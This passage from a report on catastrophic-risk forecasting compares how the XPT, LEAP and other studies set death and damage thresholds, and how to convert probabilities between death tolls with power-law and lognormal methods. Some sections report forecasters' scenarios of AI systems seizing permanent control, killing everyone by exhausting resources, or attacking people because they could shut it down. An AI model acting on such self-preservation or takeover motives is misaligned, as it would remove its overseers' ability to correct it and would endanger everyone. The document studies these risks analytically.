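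The XPT's nuclear questions left out accidents at power plants, "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material, weapons tests and accidental detonations. That probably made little difference, since the institute's experts did not think any of these could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A deliberate launch in response to a false alarm did count. The institute avoided the term "nuclear war" because it wanted to include terrorism and to avoid having to decide which conflicts are wars.

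The XPT had separate questions on biological attacks by states and by non-state actors, and defined non-state actors as people or organisations without official ties to a state. If an AI system released a pathogen on its own initiative, the attack might fit neither question. Williams suggests this gap as one reason why experts saw more danger than superforecasters in engineered pathogens overall, even though the two groups gave similar answers on bioweapons and laboratory leaks.

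Sometimes nobody can establish an event's cause, even centuries later. One theory is that plague reached Europe through the siege of Caffa, a port on the Black Sea, in 1346. If so, the Black Death was partly an act of biological warfare. Williams notes that several historians of the subject think the siege made little difference. A forecaster who accepted the theory would have to count millions of deaths under bioweapons instead of natural pandemics.

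LEAP's panel disagreed about whether AI can sensibly be separated from other causes. Some members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others saw most of the non-AI routes as substantial dangers in their own right. The institute's summary doesn't settle the matter, because it uses both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related" to describe the catastrophes in the same question. A nuclear war that begins because a general trusts a faulty AI warning would be AI-related, but many people would say the general caused it.

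The panel's numbers fit the second view better. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI, which leaves 5% for catastrophes unrelated to AI. If progress is slow, the AI figure is 2%. The median expert attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in that case, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5%. If AI were becoming part of every route to catastrophe, the remainder should be smaller when AI progresses faster. It is about the same in both cases, although medians only allow a rough calculation.

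Some catastrophes might have no single cause. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes one in which AI leads to several harms, such as disinformation and greater concentration of wealth and power, that worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Someone would then have very little basis for deciding whether AI had caused the resulting deaths.

### Deaths or dollars

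If either deaths or economic damage is enough for an event to count, the threshold that is easier to reach can account for most of the probability. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an event that meets their question on AI malfunctions at 80% before 2032, whereas LEAP's experts gave their harm event at most a 25% chance by 2031. The Metaculus question has the higher death threshold, 100 instead of 50, and covers a narrower cause, but its damage threshold is only $1 billion, compared with $100 billion in LEAP's question.

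If one person held both views, events that meet the Metaculus definition but not LEAP's would have to account for the difference between the forecasts, which is at least 55 of the 80 percentage points. Such events kill fewer than 50 people and do at least $1 billion but less than $100 billion of damage. More than two-thirds of the Metaculus probability would then be for events that qualify only because of financial damage, and many of them might kill nobody. This is only an indication, because the forecasts come from different groups and perhaps different dates.

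For LEAP's question, the death threshold is probably easier to meet than the damage threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly, so a single $100 billion event would exceed a whole year's reported losses. The FBI's figures do, however, leave out much of the damage from events such as a long power cut. The panel most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A failure of that kind could easily kill 50 people in hospitals without causing anywhere near $100 billion in damage.

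One solution is to put both harms on the same scale. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that the Manifold question counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion. An accident that killed 60 people and did $500 million of damage would count because its total is $1.1 billion, even though neither the deaths nor the damage alone would meet the threshold. This makes the two thresholds consistent, but readers still can't tell from the forecast how many deaths to expect.

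The Delphi study has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because its rubric covers ten areas of harm. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* lists the collapse of infrastructure across a continent alongside a million deaths, $100 billion of damage and the collapse of democratic norms. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment above 10%, even if organisations and governments take practical precautions. It is hard to see how unemployment caused by AI could kill a million people by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine, since it is only about 0.1% of annual world output.

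Saeri and colleagues admit that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, a single category contains harms that differ in severity by a factor of 100. Saeri and colleagues add that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks above or below 10%. An expert who gave power centralisation a high score may have been thinking only of lock-in, so the score can't be converted into a probability of any particular number of deaths.

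### Catastrophe without mass death

Some people most fear an outcome that might kill few people, such as AI systems taking permanent control of the world. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that recent legislation, including California's Senate Bill 53, already addresses it. Many people who worry about such outcomes call them existential catastrophes, but definitions of that term vary. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a working paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), compares the main ones.

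Extinction is the simplest catastrophe to define. Greaves refines it to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. "Premature" is necessary because humanity must die out eventually, and "intelligent, sentient life" includes descendants who are no longer human. But the definition leaves out outcomes that might be nearly as bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a permanent global dictatorship.

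A broader definition would count any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether a dictatorship counted would then depend on how long it lasted, so people living under it could never be sure whether it counted.

Greaves therefore prefers expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is a catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

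Here V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. An event qualifies if it destroys at least that fraction of the value that extinction would destroy.

Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 today and would be 0 after extinction. Under the dictatorship, the future is worth 5 if the regime survives and 100 if people overthrow it, so its expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover destroys 94% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if α, the minimum loss required, is 90%.

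Most writers on the subject, including Bostrom and Ord, instead define existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the dictatorship does not reduce it, because an overthrow could still lead to that future. Greaves argues that the best interpretation of "potential" is expected value.

Suppose a dictatorship is impossible to overthrow, but people only find this out years later. When they do, their estimate of the future's value collapses, though the discovery itself does no harm. Greaves avoids classing such a discovery as a catastrophe by counting only what an event would cause and ignoring what it reveals. On her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe permanently destroys "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She requires permanence to exclude disasters that cause enormous suffering but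 end quickly.

None of this would be easy to turn into a forecasting question. To decide whether an event met Greaves's definition, people would have to agree on what makes a future valuable and how likely each future was, and then choose α. The main argument for death counts is that people who disagree about all of that can still agree on whether 800 million people have died. In a forum comment collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the institute's Josh Rosenberg recalls that its researchers first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe closer to Ord's, but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, avoids the problem by considering only what it calls the "simpler question" of what could kill everyone.

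Definitions based on death counts can miss catastrophes in which most people survive. If AI systems took control but kept the economy growing and most people alive, the event would meet neither the XPT's definition of catastrophe nor its definition of extinction. It would not even meet the adversarial collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe, which requires a collapse in economic output or population. Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, while the XPT's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Part of the difference may be probability that Ord assigns to futures in which most people survive. Converting one death toll to another cannot account for that part, because such a future could involve almost any number of deaths.

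Studies can still cover these outcomes if they use a measurable indicator. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the broader question included very low self-reported well-being, which surveys can track. LEAP had a separate question on how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will classify as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two more will join them if AI progresses rapidly.

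Asking about authoritarian lock-in separately is better than adding "or authoritarian lock-in" to a death toll, because readers can see which outcome the probability is for. But the index can only show that a country is authoritarian in 2040, and Greaves's definition also requires that it stay authoritarian.

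## How much do estimates fall as the threshold rises?

Estimates fall when the threshold rises and the rest of the question stays the same, but the amount varies widely. When the XPT's threshold rose from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction, one group's median for one hazard fell by a factor of 3, and another group's median for a different hazard fell by a factor of more than 500.

To measure how much estimates fall as the threshold rises, we have to compare answers from the same panel. In the 2024 survey on nuclear catastrophe, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Two years earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the XPT's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.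 The second threshold is about 80 times as many deaths, and five extra years could hardly make reaching it more likely than reaching the first. The two groups must have disagreed about nuclear risk itself, by enough to hide the effect of the threshold.

### From a tenth of humanity to extinction

The table below shows the XPT's median estimates for 2100. Most of the superforecasters' figures come from Hadshar, but Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* provides those on pathogens. The experts are specialists in each hazard, except in the last row, which covers all the tournament's experts and uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

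| Hazard | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Ratio | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 8% | 0.55% | 15 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 | 0.85% | 0.01% | 85 |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 | – | – | – |
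| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 9 | 20% | 6% | 3 |

For a single forecaster, the ratio has a simple meaning. Extinction by 2100 would almost certainly involve a catastrophe on the XPT's definition. If some slow cause removed just under a tenth of humanity every five years from 2022, about 1.5 billion people would still be alive in 2100. So

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe)

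and a ratio of 50 to 1 means that a catastrophe has a one-in-50 chance of ending in extinction. On this reading, the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe had about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and a natural pandemic of the same size about 0.2%. These are only rough figures, because they come from medians and not from one person's answers.

The two thresholds differ by only a factor of ten in deaths (800 million and 8 billion), but over 7 billion people would survive the smallest catastrophe, while an extinction would leave fewer than 5,000. Much of the forecasters' reasoning about extinction concerned whether a disaster could reach those last few thousand people.

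### Reaching the last survivors

XPT teams pointed out that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere. Nobody would have much reason to target isolated Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra. One team noted that Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer. Only a very severe nuclear winter could kill people in all these places, and some forecasters doubted that even a global war would cause one.

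The nuclear experts' median estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because nuclear winter is also one of the main ways a war could kill a tenth of humanity, so disagreement about it should affect both estimates.

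Forecasters made a similar argument about remote survivors when discussing AI. Hadshar reports that some thought the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely challenging, and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. Others described how an AI might kill everyone without hunting anyone down, by using up resources that people need to survive or by making the planet too cold for them. An AI might also have a motive for attacking people, because they could shut it down.

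This probably explains why the ratio is so much lower for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear war ends by the time the missiles run out, but an AI system that had killed a tenth of humanity might still be running, and might be harder to stop than it was at the start.

The institute did not ask for reasons for the estimates about the worst pathogens, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One team, while discussing AI, argued that humanity would survive even the worst bioweapon if a single tribe cut itself off completely. A natural pathogen would reach such a tribe only by chance, but an engineered one might come from someone who wanted to kill everybody, a possibility that some forecasters raised in the main tournament. This difference may explain why the superforecasters' ratio is seven times as high for natural pathogens as for engineered ones.

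The 12-to-1 ratio for other natural causes, such as asteroids, is harder to explain. Forecasters may have reasoned that an asteroid could be big enough to kill everyone, whereas a nuclear arsenal has a limited size. But the probabilities are so small that the exact ratio may not mean much.

These differences also change which hazard looks most dangerous. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. AI makes up 27% of the sum of the medians for separate causes of catastrophe, and 81% of the sum for extinction. The ratio of 9 to 1 for all causes therefore depends on the mix of hazards, so there is no reason to expect it to fit any one of them.

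### Thresholds below a tenth of humanity

The XPT also had a lower threshold for pathogens, the death of more than 1% of humanity within five years. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median estimate fell from 4% at this threshold to 0.8% at the 10% threshold, a ratio of 5 to 1. For natural pathogens, it fell from 3.63% to 1%, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The steps from 1% to 10% and from 10% to extinction both multiply the deaths by ten, but the superforecasters' ratios for the second step were 80 to 1 for engineered pathogens and 560 to 1 for natural ones. A ratio from one part of the exceedance curve can therefore be badly wrong for another part.

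As the threshold rose from 1% to 10%, the biorisk experts' medians fell from 10.25% to 3% for engineered pathogens and from 8.14% to 0.85% for natural ones, ratios of 3.4 and 9.6. The groups of respondents differed, because the estimates for the 1% threshold come from the main tournament and those for the 10% threshold from the final survey, which only 73 of the 89 superforecasters and seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed.

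Half the biorisk experts skipped the last survey, which may have affected the group's ratios as much as the threshold did. The experts' probability for a natural pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity was more than twice the superforecasters', but their probability for one that kills over 10% was slightly lower than the superforecasters'. The experts may have believed this, or the most worried among them may have been the ones who skipped the last survey.

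In the XPT's AI results, leaving out a few forecasters changes the median considerably. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters who answered, but Hadshar gives a median of 0.225% for the 78 who also completed the later survey. Dividing the full group's 2.13% for catastrophe by the smaller group's 0.225% for extinction would give a ratio of 9.5, instead of the full group's 5.6.

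Forecasters' answers can also change over a few months. Williams reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was about ten times higher before the tournament, but their median for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. The ratio of their catastrophe median to their extinction median was 80 to 1 in late 2022 and may have been closer to 10 to 1 in June.

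For nuclear weapons, the XPT used a far lower threshold, more than 1,000 deaths in a single event. That question covered only the period to 2030, so the table below uses 2030 for all three thresholds.

| Group | More than 1,000 deaths | More than 10% of humanity | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Nuclear experts | 4.5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Public (college graduates) | 7% | 4% | 1% |

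The superforecasters' median falls by a factor of only 8 between the first two thresholds, although the number of deaths rises by a factor of 800,000. It falls by a factor of 500 between the last two, where deaths rise by a factor of ten. For forecasts to 2100, the median falls by a factor of 54 between the last two thresholds, so the effect of the threshold also depends on the date.

The ratio of 8 is rough, because only 37 superforecasters answered the question about 1,000 deaths, while 88 answered the other two questions. Among the nuclear experts, only 4 answered the question about 1,000 deaths, while 13 answered the other two.

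The public's estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 fell only from 7% at a threshold of 1,000 deaths to 4% at 800 million. These figures imply that roughly half or more of the events that met the lower threshold would also meet the higher one. That is hard to believe, because one bomb on one city could meet the lower threshold but would fall far short of the higher one. Many people may have been expressing general worry about nuclear weapons without thinking much about the number of deaths.

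### From 50 deaths to 800 million

LEAP's thresholds for AI are even further apart, at 50 deaths for the harm event and a tenth of humanity for the AI-related catastrophe. The median expert's probability by 2050 was 62% for the harm event. For the catastrophe, it was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. From the lower threshold to the higher one, the number of deaths rises by a factor of 16 million, and the probability falls by a factor of 62 with slow progress or 12 with rapid progress.

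Neither ratio shows the effect of the threshold alone, because only the catastrophe figures assume a particular pace of AI progress. A proper comparison needs an overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster agrees with all three medians and thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress. Their overall probability of catastrophe is

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%

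and the ratio is 28 to 1. With other weights, or with a scenario between the two, it could be anywhere from 12 to 62, as long as the probability for the middle scenario lies between 1% and 5%.

LEAP's lower threshold also includes financial damage. If half of the 62% came from events that do $100 billion in damage but kill fewer than 50 people, the probability of at least 50 deaths would be 31%. The forecaster's ratio would then be 14 instead of 28.

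A simple ratio of probabilities understates the fall when one of them is as high as 62%, because even someone who expects several harm events by 2050 can't give a probability above 100%. Event rates don't have this limit, which is why the power-law formula uses them. The medians of 62%, 5% and 1% correspond to event rates of 0.97, 0.051 and 0.010, so the rate falls by a factor of 19 for rapid progress and 96 for slow progress.

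Even a 96-fold fall is small compared with a 16-million-fold rise in the number of deaths. On average, the event rate falls by slightly less than half each time the threshold rises tenfold. The fall may be much steeper near the top, as in the XPT's nuclear forecasts, but we can't tell from LEAP's two thresholds.

### Why a ratio of medians can mislead

All the XPT and LEAP ratios above divide one median by another, or use event rates calculated from medians. These ratios may differ from the median forecaster's ratio, because the forecaster with the median estimate for catastrophe may not have the median estimate for extinction.

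| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Ben | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| Cleo | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Median | 4% | 0.5% | 2 |

Dividing the median estimate for catastrophe by the median estimate for extinction gives a ratio of 8, but the median of the three forecasters' own ratios is 2. None of the three has a ratio near 8.

Calculating each person's ratio and then taking the median is better than dividing one median by another. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in LEAP when it calculated what share of the total risk of catastrophe each person attributed to AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median share is 67%, the same as dividing the median AI risk (10%) by the median total risk (15%). Dividing the medians therefore sometimes gives the same result, but checking this requires the individual answers.

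Researchers could do the same for the XPT's thresholds, because the individual answers are public. They would have to leave out anyone who answered only one of the two questions. Ten of the 161 people who answered the question on nuclear extinction gave a probability of exactly zero, which makes the ratio of catastrophe to extinction infinite for any of them who gave catastrophe a probability above zero. Researchers could avoid this by dividing extinction by catastrophe, which gives a ratio of zero.

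A single forecaster's estimates can be compared without the problems of comparing medians. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimates Hadshar quotes, multiplied four probabilities (65%, 80%, 40% and 65%) to get a chance of about 14% that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage or something similarly serious. His estimate for an existential catastrophe by the same date is 5%. Together, these estimates imply a chance of a little over one in three that such an incident would end in existential catastrophe. This ratio describes one person's beliefs and can't replace a panel's.

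### Using a ratio from another hazard or panel

No single factor converts the XPT's median probabilities of catastrophe into its median probabilities of extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear catastrophe by their catastrophe-to-extinction ratio for AI gives a 0.7% chance of extinction, nearly ten times their actual median. Dividing their 1% for a natural-pathogen catastrophe by the all-cause ratio of 9 gives 0.11%, about 60 times their actual median.

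Even for a single hazard, the ratio depends on the panel. A 3% chance of catastrophe from an engineered pathogen becomes a 1% chance of extinction with the biorisk experts' ratio, but 0.04% with the superforecasters'. Hadshar lists the 2008 Oxford conference survey's estimates as 5% for AI killing a billion people and 5% for AI causing extinction, a ratio of 1 to 1. Taken literally, this means that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone, though the respondents may just have been giving round numbers.

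For AI, the ratio is higher among the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. The XPT also scored participants on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet. Superforecasters in the top fifth had median estimates of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of 21 to 1. The five top-scoring AI experts had a ratio of 12.5 to 1. Both ratios are at least three times that of the corresponding full group. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters may have scored well partly because many of them already knew one another's views.

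The track records of superforecasters and experts do not settle whose ratios to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions were all short-term, so the results are weak evidence of how well either group judges extinction risk. Because no single conversion factor fits every hazard or panel, it is best to use one from the same hazard, panel and date as the forecast being converted. It also helps to try another panel's ratio to see how much the answer changes.

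## How is a probability converted from one death toll to another?

Dividing one published probability by another gives a ratio that applies only to their two thresholds. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.8% chance that one would kill more than 10%. Nobody asked them about 5% of humanity or a million deaths. Estimating those probabilities requires either assuming a shape for the exceedance curve or separately judging how often a smaller disaster becomes a larger one.

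A probability can be converted from one death toll to another in three ways. The first fits a power law to a panel's estimates for two death tolls. The second also uses a power law, but estimates its steepness from past disasters. The third multiplies the probability of reaching the lower toll by the probability that a disaster that reaches it will also reach the higher one. All three methods change only the death toll, so the cause, time horizon, counting window and conditions must stay the same.

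### A power law through two answers

A power law says that multiplying the death toll by a fixed factor always divides the event rate by the same factor. If events above a toll x₁ have rate r₁, events above another toll x₂ have rate

r₂ = r₁ × (x₂/x₁)^(−α)

The tail index α sets how fast the rate falls as the death toll rises. A toll ten times as high has a tenth of the rate if α = 1, and about a third if α = 0.5. A power law is a straight line with slope −α on an exceedance curve that has logarithmic axes and shows rates instead of probabilities.

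Two answers from the same panel are enough to find α. Dividing both sides of the formula by r₁ and taking logarithms gives

α = ln(r₁/r₂) / ln(x₂/x₁)

The superforecasters' 4% corresponds to an event rate of 0.0408, and their 0.8% to a rate of 0.0080. The rate falls by a factor of 5.08 when the threshold rises by a factor of 10, so α is ln(5.08)/ln(10), or 0.71.

The conversion to 5% of humanity then takes four steps.

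1. Put both thresholds in the same unit. Here x₁ is 1% and x₂ is 5%, so x₂/x₁ is 5.
2. Turn the known probability into an event rate: −ln(1 − 0.04) = 0.0408.
3. Multiply by (x₂/x₁)^(−α). Since 5^(−0.71) is 0.32, the new rate is 0.0131.
4. Turn the rate back into a probability: 1 − e^(−0.0131) = 1.3%.

The method assumes that events occur independently and that α is constant from x₁ to x₂. Neither assumption matters much in this example, because any coherent probability for the threshold of 5% of humanity must lie between 0.8% and 4%, whatever the shape of the curve.

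Extending the line beyond the two answers is riskier. In a population of 8 billion, 1% is 80 million people, so a million deaths is one-eightieth of that threshold. The rate rises by a factor of 80^0.71, or about 22, to 0.90, which gives a probability of 59%. Multiplying the 4% directly by 22 would misleadingly give 88%.

The 59% also depends on the size of the population. If the population has grown to 10 billion, 1% of humanity is 100 million people, and the converted probability for a million deaths rises to 65%.

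Other pairs of answers from the XPT give quite different values of α. The superforecasters' answers give 0.57 for natural pathogens, and the biorisk experts' answers give 0.55 for engineered pathogens and 1.0 for natural ones. Some of this variation may arise because the set of respondents differed between the two thresholds.

Published sources also differ on what the forecasters answered. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that superforecasters gave a 0.85% probability, and experts 4%, to an engineered pathogen killing more than 10% of humanity. Williams reports 0.8% and 3%. Using Clancy's figures instead of Williams's lowers α from 0.71 to 0.68 for the superforecasters and from 0.55 to 0.42 for the experts.

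### Does the line hold for smaller disasters?

The XPT included some questions with much lower thresholds, which can be used to test the line. According to Clancy, the superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050. If α is 0.71, a line through that estimate predicts 1.7 events with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 and 44 with more than 1,000.

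The superforecasters expected far fewer events than the power law predicts. Williams reports that their median forecasts for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by other groups. For events killing more than 1,000 people, the medians were one attack by states, one by other groups, and 0.68 laboratory escapes. Even if all these events involved engineered pathogens and every laboratory escape killed more than 100,000 people, the totals would be only 0.87 events above 100,000 deaths and 2.7 above 1,000. The power law predicts twice as many at the higher threshold and 16 times as many at the lower one.

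The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 0.3% probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This is also much lower than the figure of about 4% a year that comes from extending the superforecasters' answers for 2030 down to the same toll.

Historical disasters follow a similar pattern. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe* lists wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters by the share of humanity they killed. Since 1500, disasters that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity have occurred about twice a century. Above that threshold, Steinhardt finds that the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, which means an α of about 1. Extending this relationship down to 0.1% of humanity predicts 20 disasters a century, but the records contain only about 8. Some small disasters, especially older ones,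 must be missing from the records, so the true gap is probably narrower.

In all of these cases, the curve is flatter at low death tolls than the line through the high ones, so the 59% estimate for a million deaths is probably too high.

### Taking the exponent from history

Many studies publish a probability for only one threshold, which is not enough to estimate α. In that case, α can be estimated from historical disasters, while the frequency still comes from the forecast.

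Borrowing only the steepness makes sense if the mix of large and small disasters changes less than their frequency. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for this in epidemics between 1600 and 1945. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, but a single distribution of sizes fitted the whole period. Assuming that distribution still holds, they estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once every 91 years at the 1918 rate of epidemics, and about once every 400 years at today's rate.

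The method has four steps.

1. Collect past events of the same kind as the one in the forecast, and measure them in the same way.
2. Choose a cut-off and discard every event below it.
3. For each remaining event, take the logarithm of its toll divided by the cut-off. Average these logarithms. One divided by the average is α.
4. Use this α with the forecast's single probability in the power-law formula.

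The cut-off is necessary because power laws usually describe only the largest events. Raising it excludes more of the events that don't fit, but leaves fewer to measure.

A few events can change the estimate of α substantially, as in Steinhardt's list of 17 disasters since 230 BC that each killed at least 1% of humanity in under ten years. With a cut-off of 1%, the Black Death, at 27.2%, contributes ln(27.2), or 3.3, and the First World War, at 1.1%, contributes 0.1. The average of all 17 is 0.73, so α is about 1/0.73, or 1.4, with a standard error of about 0.3. Steinhardt's value of 1 is a little over one standard error below this. Without the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian, whose death tolls historians can only guess at, α would be 2.3, a much steeper slope.

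#### Wars

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the data were consistent with a power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. Below that cut-off, the distribution departs slightly from a power law.

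The exponent of 1.53 corresponds to a tail index of 0.53. Many researchers report the exponent for the probability of a toll of exactly x, which is always one higher than the exponent for a toll of at least x. Converting between thresholds requires the smaller exponent, so the rate falls by a factor of 3.4 for every tenfold rise in deaths. Using 1.53 by mistake would give a factor of 34.

Other data on conflicts give similar results. Subtracting one from the exponents in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) gives 0.54, 0.63 and 0.64 for three databases of conflict deaths, and 0.48 for disasters such as earthquakes, floods and industrial accidents.

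The Second World War provides a rough check on the formula. It killed 16.6 million people in battle, 2,356 times Clauset's cut-off. Wars above the cut-off began about once every 3.5 years, so an α of 0.53 implies a 37% chance per century of a war at least as deadly. Clauset's model gives 43%. The two figures are close partly because the Second World War is one of the 51 wars used to estimate α. Raising α by its reported uncertainty of 0.07 reduces the 37% to 23%, and lowering it by the same amount increases the 37% to 55%.

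The definition of an event matters even more. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares whole wars with the individual attacks and battles inside them. The tail index is between 0.5 and 0.7 for whole wars but about 1.5 for events within a war. A tenfold rise in the threshold therefore divides the rate by about 4 for wars and by about 32 for events within a war. The paper's simulations suggest that these indices are compatible, because adding up many events with the higher index produces wars with the lower one. Clauset notes that power laws also describe terrorist attacks well, but an index for whole wars would probably be too low for a forecast about a single attack.

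#### Epidemics

Estimates for epidemics vary more. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people, and fitted the tail to the 25 with more than about 200,000 deaths. They estimate the inverse of α at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so α is about 0.62. One standard error either way gives a range of 0.47 to 0.91 for α.

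Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same epidemics and estimated α at 0.34 with a cut-off of 33,000 deaths. Corral found that α keeps rising with the cut-off, so there may be no single correct value.

Marani and colleagues' estimate is 0.71, almost exactly the figure from the superforecasters' answers. The match is only limited support for that figure, because Marani and colleagues measured intensity (deaths per year as a share of the world's population), whereas the XPT's question added up deaths over five years. The two measures should have the same tail index if an epidemic's length is unrelated to its intensity, but long epidemics may well be milder. Marani and colleagues also left out every epidemic after 1945, along with earlier ones that vaccines or treatments had ended, so their estimate describes diseases that ran their course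 without modern medicine. The result does not depend on precise death tolls, though. The fit remained similar when they changed each epidemic's intensity at random by up to 50% in either direction, 10,000 times.

#### How much the choice of α matters

The table starts from the superforecasters' 4% probability of a death toll above 1% of humanity and converts it using five of these exponents. The exponents for wars and for all disasters don't really apply to pathogens, but they show how a different slope changes the result.

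| Source of α | α | More than 1 million deaths | More than 5% of humanity | More than 10% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corral, epidemics above 33,000 deaths | 0.34 | 17% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Clauset, wars between states | 0.53 | 34% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics above 200,000 deaths | 0.62 | 46% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemics by intensity | 0.71 | 60% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
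| Steinhardt, all disasters above 1% of humanity | 1.0 | 96% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Across the table, the probability for a death toll of 5% of humanity varies by a factor of about 3, and the probability for 10% varies by a factor of more than 4. For a million deaths, the probability ranges from 17% to 96%, and the underlying event rate varies by a factor of nearly 18. The error grows as the thresholds get further apart. Raising α by 0.1 changes the rate by 26% when the thresholds differ by a factor of 10, and by 55% when they differ by a factor of 80.

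### Curves that bend

Besides a power law, the tail could follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. On logarithmic axes, the lognormal's exceedance curve gets steadily steeper as the toll rises. A straight line fitted to the part above a cut-off therefore gives a higher α when the cut-off is higher, as Corral found for epidemics.

Corral fitted a lognormal to all 72 epidemics and then simulated 72 death tolls from it. The simulated tolls produced the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as evidence of a power law. A power law fitted the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths well enough, but the lognormal fitted significantly better once smaller epidemics were included.

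Corral's lognormal converts the superforecasters' 4% to 1.2% for 5% of humanity, close to the power law's 1.3%, and to 0.7% for 10% of humanity, close to their actual answer of 0.8%. For a million deaths, it gives 37%, compared with the power law's 59%. The lognormal does better than the power law on the XPT's lower thresholds. Starting from the superforecasters' 1.5% for 2050, it predicts 0.4 events above 100,000 deaths and 0.8 above 1,000, while the power law predicts 1.7 and 44. The superforecasters expected 2 bioweapon attacks above 1,000 deaths, so the lognormal's 0.8 may be too low, but the power law's 44 is too high by a much larger factor.

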